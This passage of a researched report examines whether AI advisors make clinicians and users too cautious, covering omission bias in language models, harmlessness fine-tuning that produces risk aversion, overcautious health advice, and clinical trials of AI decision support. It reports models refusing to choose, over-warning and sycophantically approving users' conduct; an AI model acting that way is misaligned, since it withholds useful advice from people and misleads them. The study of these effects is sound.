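The result for GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where four models, including GPT-4o, leaned heavily toward inaction on average. Different scenarios or instructions could explain the discrepancy. Either way, a model's lean in one set of dilemmas is a poor guide to its lean in another, and presumably an even poorer guide to what it would write about warfarin.

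The percentages also overstate how often models behave this way on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which the five schools disagreed because they expected these to bring out omission bias. On average, the eight main models did nothing both times on 30% of the chosen pairs but only 17% of a random sample from the whole pool. For the five supplementary models, the averages were 17% and 7.5%. The rate rose with the amount of disagreement, which resembles Ritov and Baron's finding that missing information made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

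None of the 13 models is among the leading systems of late 2026. Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024. The basic test also required a "yes" or "no" with no reasoning or refusals, whereas a doctor who consults a model usually gets an explanation. In ordinary use, models sometimes decline to choose, a kind of inaction that a forced choice leaves out. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* had to repeat its questions when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet replied that an AI has no moral preferences.

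### Instructions that helped and instructions that backfired

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of instructing the eight main models to think before answering. The figures are averages across the models.

| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
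| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step removed the models' average lean toward inaction. They did nothing in both cases of a pair about as often as they intervened in both. Part of the drop in omission bias was therefore a rise in action bias, but the models also became more consistent, favoring the same outcome in 72% of pairs, up from 64%.

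Stating a principle first would have worked about as well if not for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, where it raised the share of double inaction from 49% to 90%. Across the other seven models, the average share fell from 27% to 11%.

Telling models to argue against their first answer, a standard remedy for bias in people, worsened omission bias in six of the eight models. Telling them to imagine the reversed default worsened it in all eight. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of double inaction rose from 6% to 68%. Both instructions had the model commit to an answer before reasoning, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the later reasoning justified an early "no". An advisor that criticizes a doctor's plan is in a different position because the doctor gave the first answer.

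Lee and colleagues also think that step-by-step reasoning helps because it leads models to bring up moral principles, but their own check gives this limited support. They looked at 517 cases in which a model had at first done nothing twice. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 of these became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 switched to intervening twice, which shows action bias. The models named an ethical theory or principle in 38% of the cases that became consistent and 44% of those that switched to action bias.

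### Chatbot training as a cause

Language models first learn to predict text from large collections of writing. Companies then fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller set of examples or ratings, so that they behave like helpful and harmless assistants. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to see which stage produced the biases. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no". The version without fine-tuning showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

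Centaur's result suggests that these biases depend on the content of the fine-tuning rather than on fine-tuning itself. Chatbots are commonly fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers, but Maier told Dolan that these ratings can't be relied on to catch such biases. A rater who sees one cautious answer at a time can't tell that the model would have been equally cautious about the opposite choice.

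However, the comparison involved only one family of models. A model without chatbot training may also show no lean either way just because it answers such questions erratically. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning.

### Risk aversion in investment

Research on investment shows more directly what training for harmlessness can do. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) offered 30 models an imaginary $10 and asked how much they would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the money or losing it all. The average answers ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B Chat to the full $10 for another model.

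They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model with little previous training of this kind, on questions paired with a good and a bad answer, with about 60 questions each for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The original model invested $6.98 on average. The version trained for harmlessness always invested $5, and the version trained on all three sets invested $1.82. The training didn't obviously damage the model, which did slightly better than before on a test of general ability.

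But $1.82 isn't too little to invest, because an even chance of doubling or losing the stake has an expected gain of zero. An investor who holds back gives up nothing on average, so this test can't detect excessive caution.

In a more realistic test, the models divided money between American shares and government bonds for a month, using figures on past returns and risk. With figures from normal times, the original model put 54% into shares and the fully trained one put in 35%. With figures from recessions, they put in 43% and 4%. The gap was widest in recessions, when shares often lose money and avoiding them may be wise.

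The best evidence of actual harm comes from a forecasting task. The models read transcripts of companies' calls about their results and predicted whether each company would increase its investment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's average prediction was 0.124. Training for harmlessness alone lowered it to 0.050, and training on all three sets lowered it to 0.001, which amounts to predicting no change almost every time. Training on any one set made the predictions a better guide to what companies later spent, apparently because a little extra caution corrected the model's optimism. Training on all three apparently made the model so cautious that its predictions no longer had a statistically significant relationship with later spending.

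Instructions did not fully undo the caution. When Ouyang and colleagues told the fully trained model to seek risk, it still invested less than the original model did under the same instruction. A risk advisor trained this way might stay cautious even if a hospital told it not to be.

The study used a tiny training set and a small model from 2023, so its effect sizes are weak evidence about current systems. Its later version, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models and reports that a 10% higher score on an ethics test is associated with 2% to 8% less appetite for risk.

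### Health advice

Cautious health advice often tells people to do more, such as see a doctor or have a test. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that chatbots are too cautious about health and that this harms people with severe anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A warning about an unlikely danger can lead these users to check themselves repeatedly, seek needless tests or avoid clinics for fear of infection.

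Guo and colleagues' own evidence is slight. They put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model in August 2025. Two co-authors who have or have had obsessive-compulsive disorder wrote the questions, and one of them also classified the answers. A second person classified a sample of ten, and the two classifiers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study tested only for excessive caution, so it could not show whether a model also missed emergencies.

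They cite work by Wong and colleagues that bears more directly on what risk advisors write. Two search tools that summarize web pages, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, answered questions from users worried about the complications of medical procedures. At most 5% of the answers mentioned that a complication was rare, and at most 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. People who worry about risk advisors assume something close to this, a list of harms with no figures and no benefits. Leaving out the figures probably makes the harms more off-putting, as in the experiment with the imaginary drug.

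The questions probably caused some of this imbalance, since the users had asked about complications. Wong and colleagues also found that asking why something is dangerous brought up different sources from asking why it is safe. Software that prompts a model only for what could go wrong with a prescription builds in the same imbalance.

A model doing triage, which means deciding who needs urgent care, can over-refer by sending people to hospital who could have stayed at home, or under-refer by telling people who need help now to wait. Counting these errors equally is misleading, because a missed emergency is usually much worse. Suppose a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as a needless visit. Going to hospital is then the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A model that followed this rule exactly could send dozens of healthy people to hospital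 for every one who needed it, and reporting only the share of needless visits would make the model look overcautious.

The threshold doesn't justify sending everyone. One question that Guo and colleagues used came from a person with chest pain that doctors had evaluated more than 20 times and found benign. If the chance of an emergency is now 0.1%, another visit causes 0.999 units of expected harm and prevents only 0.05. Advice that suits most people with chest pain is too cautious for this person, and the model can distinguish this case from the others only if it takes the history into account.

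### Models that lean toward action

Some models readily recommend drastic action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1-mini on two dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. GPT-4o never advised pushing him, while o1-mini advised it 40.1% of the time and refused to answer another 33.1% of the time.

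In both dilemmas acting saves more lives, so a model that chooses by the number of lives saved will appear to favour action. Separating a preference for saving more lives from a preference for acting would require a version in which the trolley is already heading for the one person and pulling the lever would send it toward the larger group. Still, the result fits the finding that step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias in OMIT.

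Models also tend to approve of what their users have already done. The Decoder describes research by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which eleven models judged people's accounts of their own behavior. Other people approved of the behavior 39% of the time. The models' approval rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, or roughly 77% to 94%. In one case, a person hung their trash on a tree in a park because there were no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their trash home.

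A model with this tendency would make a poor risk advisor because it would approve plans too readily, whereas people worry that AI advisors urge too much caution. It would be inclined to approve a doctor's plan to prescribe warfarin, and equally inclined to approve a plan to withhold the drug. The model's instructions could matter a great deal, because a request for a second opinion invites approval less than a user's account of their own conduct does.

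### Whether the advice changes people's judgments

A biased model affects decisions only if people take its advice. Lee and colleagues cite a paper by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) whose title states that ChatGPT's "inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment". If so, the way someone phrases a question could affect what they conclude is right.

People seem open to such advice. Maier told Dolan about another study in which people rated moral advice from language models as slightly more trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In *A moral Turing test*, 153 people read moral judgments written by other people or by two versions of GPT-3.5, and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. The study also covers how far people agree with such judgments, but agreement is weaker evidence of influence than a change of mind, because readers may already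 have held the same view.

Nobody has shown that the bias toward inaction, in particular, carries over to users. Cheung and colleagues measured only the advice, and Maier calls its effect on people an open question. Even if users followed the models' tendency to answer "no", they would not all move in the same direction, because those who asked whether to quit a job would stay and those who asked whether to stay would quit.

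## Trials of AI advisors with working clinicians

A model that leans toward inaction can affect patients only if clinicians act on its advice. Trials in clinics and hospitals have recorded what clinicians do when they have an AI advisor. If the advisor makes them too cautious, we would expect them to withhold useful treatment or order tests and referrals that have no benefit.

### AI Consult in daily use

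AI Consult, the advisor at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, marks its responses green, yellow or red, and clinicians have to acknowledge the red ones. The first version, in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically.

Korom and colleagues studied the new version in early 2025 across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to see the advice. For the others, the software only recorded the warnings it would have shown.

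A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen advice. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The panel counted both missing care and inappropriate care as errors. Clinicians with AI Consult left out important tests less often and prescribed the wrong drug less often, and no type of error became more common.

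At first the warnings had little effect. The share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved started at 35 to 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the advisor and stayed at 40% among the rest. Pressure from managers may therefore have contributed as much to the drop as the warnings did.

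That pressure could encourage too much caution, because a clinician who is ranked on unresolved warnings has a reason to obey even the wrong ones. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan ended on red and 34% of those where it ended on green. So the warnings were informative, but the physicians found no error in about a third of the plans that ended on red. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

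Other warnings recommended that clinicians do more. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to the software's advice, which was to examine the patient's heart and lungs more closely. Among clinicians who had access, an infant with low oxygen levels died after red warnings recommended giving oxygen, although it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

The fall in errors may overstate the improvement in care. The panel saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the difference could reflect better record-keeping. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

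Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the advisor were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. Patients' reactions are also a poor test of whether a clinician was right to withhold a drug, since those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%).

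### The Kenyan randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed at the same network from April to July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

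The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, slightly unfavorable to the AI. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the AI but is not statistically significant.

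The likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. The trial randomized clinicians, not patients, and the officers with AI Consult happened to see more patients at some clinics than at others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group was concentrated, the raw comparison would make the advisor look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

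| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where failure is rare | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

In this example, the AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis avoids this problem by mainly comparing patients within the same clinic. In a related analysis, the estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

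Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the advisor's effect lies between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more, so a large increase in short-term failures is unlikely. But two weeks is too short to reveal the harm of some cautious decisions. For example, a patient whose clinician puts off treating high blood pressure would rarely have a stroke that soon.

### Checks for withheld care

The trial also recorded some diagnoses and treatments, which offer a more direct check on whether clinicians held back:

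| What the researchers counted | Without AI | With AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed to a patient with a fever of at least 38 °C | 79% of 170 | 76% of 145 | not given |
| Antibiotic correctly prescribed or withheld, same patients | 46% of 170 | 42% of 145 | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% of 2,783 | 4.7% of 2,799 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
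| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 24% of 153 | 17% of 132 | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Patient classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% of 2,896 | 50% of 2,904 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

Clinicians with AI Consult did not clearly prescribe fewer antibiotics to patients with fever. Across all patients, adjusted spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per person with the advisor, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics or prescribed slightly fewer. Since antibiotics are often overused, a small reduction would not by itself suggest too much caution.

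The blood-pressure figures are closer to what excessive caution would produce. Clinicians diagnosed and started treating about 13 of every 1,000 adults without AI Consult and 8 of every 1,000 with it. But these rates represent only 36 and 23 patients, and the difference could reflect the uneven mix of clinics. After adjustment, the odds of starting treatment after a diagnosis could plausibly have been anywhere from 63% lower to 23% higher with AI Consult. The trial therefore can't establish whether clinicians withheld this treatment.

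The diabetes result was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model helped clinicians recognize that some of these patients already had diabetes, so they no longer counted as only at risk. But they report almost the same number of diagnosed patients in both groups (33 without AI Consult and 32 with it). Testing was rare in both groups, and about three quarters of diagnosed patients in each started treatment.

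A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They considered 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. At least 484 of these came from clinicians who had followed the advice at least in part, because only 232 responses were rejections. Since most of the advice was sound, the panel apparently thought clinicians should have followed more of it.

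The clinicians in this trial seem to have been willing to disagree with the computer. They accepted some of its advice, adapted some and rejected some, so a hospital that enforced every red warning could get quite different results.

### A second opinion in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares each clinician's plan for a patient before and after advice. At two clinics in the city of Kano, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, received comments from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the treatment, and later judged both plans without being told which was which.

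The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their tests for 33%. A single response from the model can give reasons both to add care and to cut it back. For example, for a patient with a joint problem and high blood pressure, the model recommended measuring her blood pressure again and starting or adjusting treatment if it stayed high. It also warned that naproxen, the painkiller in the plan, could make her blood pressure worse.

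On average, the advice made the plans slightly fuller. The physicians found that 38.3% of the original plans lacked a needed medication and 41.1% lacked care instructions. The advice lowered these shares by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points. The share with an incorrect or unnecessary medication stayed at about 21%. By another measure, the advice raised the number of drugs that the physician had not prescribed by about 5 per 100 patients. If the advice had made health workers afraid of treatment, they would more likely have dropped drugs.

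The advice also increased unhelpful testing. The number of tests that physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. The researchers offered extra tests for three common conditions, so they could check whether the health workers were testing the right people:

| Condition | Tested in the original plan | Tested in the revised plan | Tested by the physician | Patients with the condition |
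|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The extra tests found almost nothing. The health workers missed 45 of the 49 patients with anemia before the advice and 44 after it. They added 15 tests for urinary tract infection and found one more case. Those tests might still be worthwhile, because each costs about 50 cents, or $7.50 per additional infection found. Abaluck and colleagues point out that this could change if the cost included patients' time and the contribution to antibiotic resistance.

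The instructions to the model may explain why the advice reduced one kind of testing and increased another. The researchers had refined the prompt in earlier trials to prevent excessive testing. They instructed the model to recommend only critical tests, and to advise malaria tests only when nothing else explained a fever. But they also instructed it to recommend anemia tests for chronic tiredness or dizziness. Without the instructions that limited testing, the model might have added more tests.

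Health workers can misapply even sensible cautious advice. In one case, the model recommended confirming malaria with a positive test before starting treatment. The health worker did the opposite, removing the test from the plan and keeping the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was appropriate.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They still said the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. The physicians saw little or no reduction in the harm the plans might cause.

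For 59 patients chosen partly because the original plans looked harmful, academic physicians who read the notes afterwards judged that the advice cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had treated the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could be chance. The academics gave more credit for extra attention to high blood pressure. They may have understood its long-term dangers better, or the treating physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to benefit. Ratings based on notes, like those in the first Kenyan study, can therefore be more favorable to an advisor than ratings from physicians who have met the patient.

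The Nigerian study can't show whether patients would have benefited, because the clinics never carried out the health workers' plans. The health workers also had no reason to fear blame for a bad outcome. If fear of blame makes clinicians more cautious after a warning, this study would underestimate how much warnings increase caution.

### Mammography in Sweden

In breast screening, the cautious choice is to call a woman back for more tests. An AI system that made radiologists too cautious would lead them to recall more women, including more healthy women.

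Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, had earlier reported the recalls and the cancers found:

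| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancer found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled without cancer being found | 772 | 765 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers. Gommers and colleagues found that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If they had only become more cautious, they would also have recalled many more healthy women.

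It is less clear how much the women benefited. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, though about half of the extra ones were high-grade. Caution can lead to treatment of harmless cancers, which isn't counted as a false alarm because the cancers are real.

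Screening programs elsewhere have had similar results, though without randomization. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, recalls in Denmark's program fell by about a fifth with AI, and cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings. In Germany, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 and recalls barely changed.

AI can also prompt doctors to find and remove more growths during colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Much of the increase came from small adenomas. The trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer developed cancer, so it is unknown how many of the extra removals were worthwhile.

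### Heart tracings and hospital wards

AI warnings based on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, have mostly led doctors to diagnose more and act sooner. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes an early American trial of 22,641 patients in which alerts about possible weak pumping of the heart led to more diagnoses of the condition. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients with alerts about a serious type of heart attack. Emergency patients typically waited 82 minutes for doctors to reopen the blocked artery with a balloon when the alerts were on, and 96 minutes when they were off.

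The best evidence that such warnings can save lives is a trial of 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 physicians, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. For patients in the intervention group, the physicians received an AI report on the ECG and a warning if it suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was about 31% lower with the intervention (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90).

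So a warning about a bad outcome does not have to make doctors hold back. Unlike the bleeding alert for warfarin, these warnings describe what may happen if nobody intervenes. A lower death rate also doesn't show what the physicians did differently. They could have added useful treatments for some patients and needless tests for others, and the average would still have improved.

*Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a 2013 trial at one American hospital in which software alerted the nurse manager to patients at high risk of deteriorating. The alerts identified these patients accurately but did not change how many went to intensive care or died.

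*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a more favorable result from a study of 35,627 ward admissions. An AI system raised alerts for 2,906 of them. Cardiac arrest followed in 1.06% of these cases when staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, compared with 2.07% when they did not. After adjustment, in-hospital deaths were also about a third less common among patients who got a response.

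But the researchers did not randomize who got a response. Staff may have responded faster to patients they thought they could help, and less often to dying patients who had declined further treatment. A patient whose heart stopped soon after the alert would also have had less time to get a response, which could make responding look more protective than it was.

Alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can also prompt too much treatment. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in use at hospitals scored only 0.63 in an independent test, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors who followed such a model would give many patients antibiotics they didn't need, and might wrongly withhold treatment when it showed a low risk.

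### Why a threshold shift could go unnoticed

None of these trials was designed to measure a threshold shift. Most compared clinicians' overall actions or patients' overall outcomes with and without an advisor. Those overall results can stay the same even when clinicians become less willing to accept risk.

Suppose that clinicians would normally treat 100 of every 1,000 patients. An advisor prompts them to treat 10 patients they had overlooked, but deters them from treating 10 others who would have benefited. They still treat 100, so a trial that counted treatments would find no change. Something like this may have happened in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where the rejection rate barely changed although participants appeared to become much less tolerant of risk.

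Clinicians can also learn from colleagues who use the advisor. One clinician at Penda noticed better notes among colleagues who didn't have AI Consult. If a cautious habit spread the same way, it would affect both groups, and comparing them would understate the advisor's effect. A short trial could also miss gradual changes in behavior. The Kenyan randomized trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, whereas tennis umpires took more than a year to adjust fully to electronic review.

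The mammography trial comes closest to showing whether AI improved clinicians' judgment or just made them more cautious, because later tests showed which of the recalled women had cancer, and two years of follow-up revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. Decisions about drugs such as warfarin can rarely be checked this way. If a patient goes without the drug and has no stroke, nobody can tell whether the doctor was too cautious or the patient never needed it.

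## How to test for excessive caution and reduce it

Counting doctors' mistakes won't show whether an AI advisor has made them too cautious. An advisor can reduce the number of mistakes and still leave patients worse off, because failing to treat someone who needs treatment is often much worse than treating someone who doesn't.

### Why fewer errors can mean worse care

Suppose two groups of doctors each see 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need a certain treatment. Only one group has an advisor. As in the warfarin example, treating a patient who needs it gains 10 units, and treating one who doesn't loses 1.

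| | Without the advisor | With the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, of the 200 who need it | 160 | 150 |
| Treated, of the 800 who don't | 80 | 24 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 + 80 = 120 | 50 + 24 = 74 |
| Correct decisions | 88.0% | 92.6% |
| Total value | 1,600 − 80 = 1,520 | 1,500 − 24 = 1,476 |

The doctors with the advisor make 46 fewer mistakes. They spare 56 patients a needless treatment, which prevents 56 units of harm, but they miss 10 more patients who need treatment, which causes 100 units. Their patients are 44 units worse off overall.

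The advisor makes outcomes worse overall only if the benefit of a needed treatment is more than 5.6 times the harm of a needless one (56 divided by 10).

| Benefit, if harm is 1 | Action threshold | Value without the advisor | Value with the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 126 |
| 5 | 17% | 720 | 726 |
| 10 | 9% | 1,520 | 1,476 |
| 20 | 5% | 3,120 | 2,976 |

In the last row, treating all 1,000 patients would be worth 3,200 units, so both groups of doctors are too cautious.

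Accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, as in the first row, but in medical decisions they are rarely equally bad. A patient with a 30% chance of needing warfarin probably doesn't need it, so withholding the drug is the more accurate choice. But prescribing it has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls accuracy an "improper" measure at most thresholds that matter in medicine, because a model with the wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones.

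They use the example of surgery for ovarian tumors. Many doctors recommend the more extensive operation when the chance of cancer is at least 10%, so they accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. Researchers asked clinicians from several countries what threshold was reasonable, and their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. The advisor in the example would do harm if the threshold were 5% and good if it were 40%.

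An audit should therefore report results for the whole range of reasonable values. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a standard way to do this. For each threshold, the analyst calculates the net benefit:

```
net benefit = needed treatments / patients
              − (needless treatments / patients) × threshold / (1 − threshold)
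```

At a threshold of 1/11, the net benefit is 0.1520 without the advisor and 0.1476 with it. Using the advisor is therefore equivalent to having 4.4 more patients per 1,000 miss a treatment they need, with no change in needless treatment. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a test or model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of values that reasonable doctors and patients hold.

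The doctors with the advisor are better at telling the two kinds of patient apart. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each kind of patient, they could have treated about 180 of the 200 while treating 80 of the 800, for a total of 1,720 units. But they also began to require stronger evidence before treating, which more than cancelled the gain.

A trial of this size would probably miss the problem. The fall in needless treatments, from 80 to 24, is too large to be chance, but the fall in needed treatments, from 160 to 150, could easily be chance. The published result might well be "less overtreatment, with no significant loss of needed care". To reliably detect a fall from 80% to 75%, a trial would need about 1,100 patients who need treatment in each group, which means enrolling about 5,500 patients per group. Vickers and colleagues argue that a hospital that has to choose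 now should pick the option with the higher expected value, whether or not the difference is significant. Confidence intervals help the hospital decide whether to pay for more research.

### Measuring a change in caution

The best way to make the comparison is to assign doctors at random and run the advisor silently for the control group, as Penda did. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) recommends collecting everything needed to calculate the control patients' risks, even if that takes costly tests, because a risk tool's effect depends on the risk it displays. Comparing decisions at each level of risk is more likely to reveal a shift in doctors' threshold for prescribing than comparing overall prescribing rates, because such a shift affects only patients at intermediate risk.

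Kappen and colleagues prefer to randomize doctors or practices, because a doctor who sees warnings for some patients may start treating the others differently. But the two groups of doctors may then have different kinds of patients, as happened in the Kenyan trial. Recording each group's decisions before the advisor is switched on helps researchers correct for this.

To find out why prescribing fell, researchers can have some doctors estimate risks and others make decisions, as Green and Chen did with laypeople. The first group should estimate the risks of both stroke and bleeding, because a message about bleeding could make a stroke seem less likely. Telling everyone the average rates of both would guard against the ranking problem in Green and Chen's experiment.

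Reversing the default, as in the OMIT tests of language models, can separate fear of bleeding from reluctance to act. Half the doctors would have to order warfarin themselves, and the other half would have to cancel an order that the software creates for every patient with atrial fibrillation. Invented figures show what to look for:

| | Patients who get warfarin if the doctor must order it | Patients who get warfarin unless the doctor cancels it |
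|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 70% |
| Warning that makes doctors fear bleeding | 45% | 55% |
| Warning that makes doctors reluctant to act | 45% | 80% |

A study that used only the first version would get 45% in both cases.

### Counting the harm of withheld treatment

Researchers also have to look as carefully for harm from withheld or delayed treatment as for harm from treatment. The Pennsylvania trial of the near hard stop had the opposite gap, because it counted delayed treatments but not the bleeds that the stop prevented.

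A trial can easily miss delays unless it records when people make each decision. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes University of Michigan research on a sepsis detection tool that often flagged patients only after clinicians suspected sepsis. RealKM reports that some doctors delayed treatment while waiting for the tool to confirm their suspicion, but it gives no figures.

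An audit for excessive caution has to follow everyone who was eligible for the drug, because counting only the patients who came to harm is misleading. Amin, Ghaly and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines*, cite a study of 94,474 stroke patients with a history of atrial fibrillation, 84% of whom had no prescription for an anticoagulant before the stroke. This figure is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems, because it leaves out the untreated patients who never had a stroke and the treated patients who bled.

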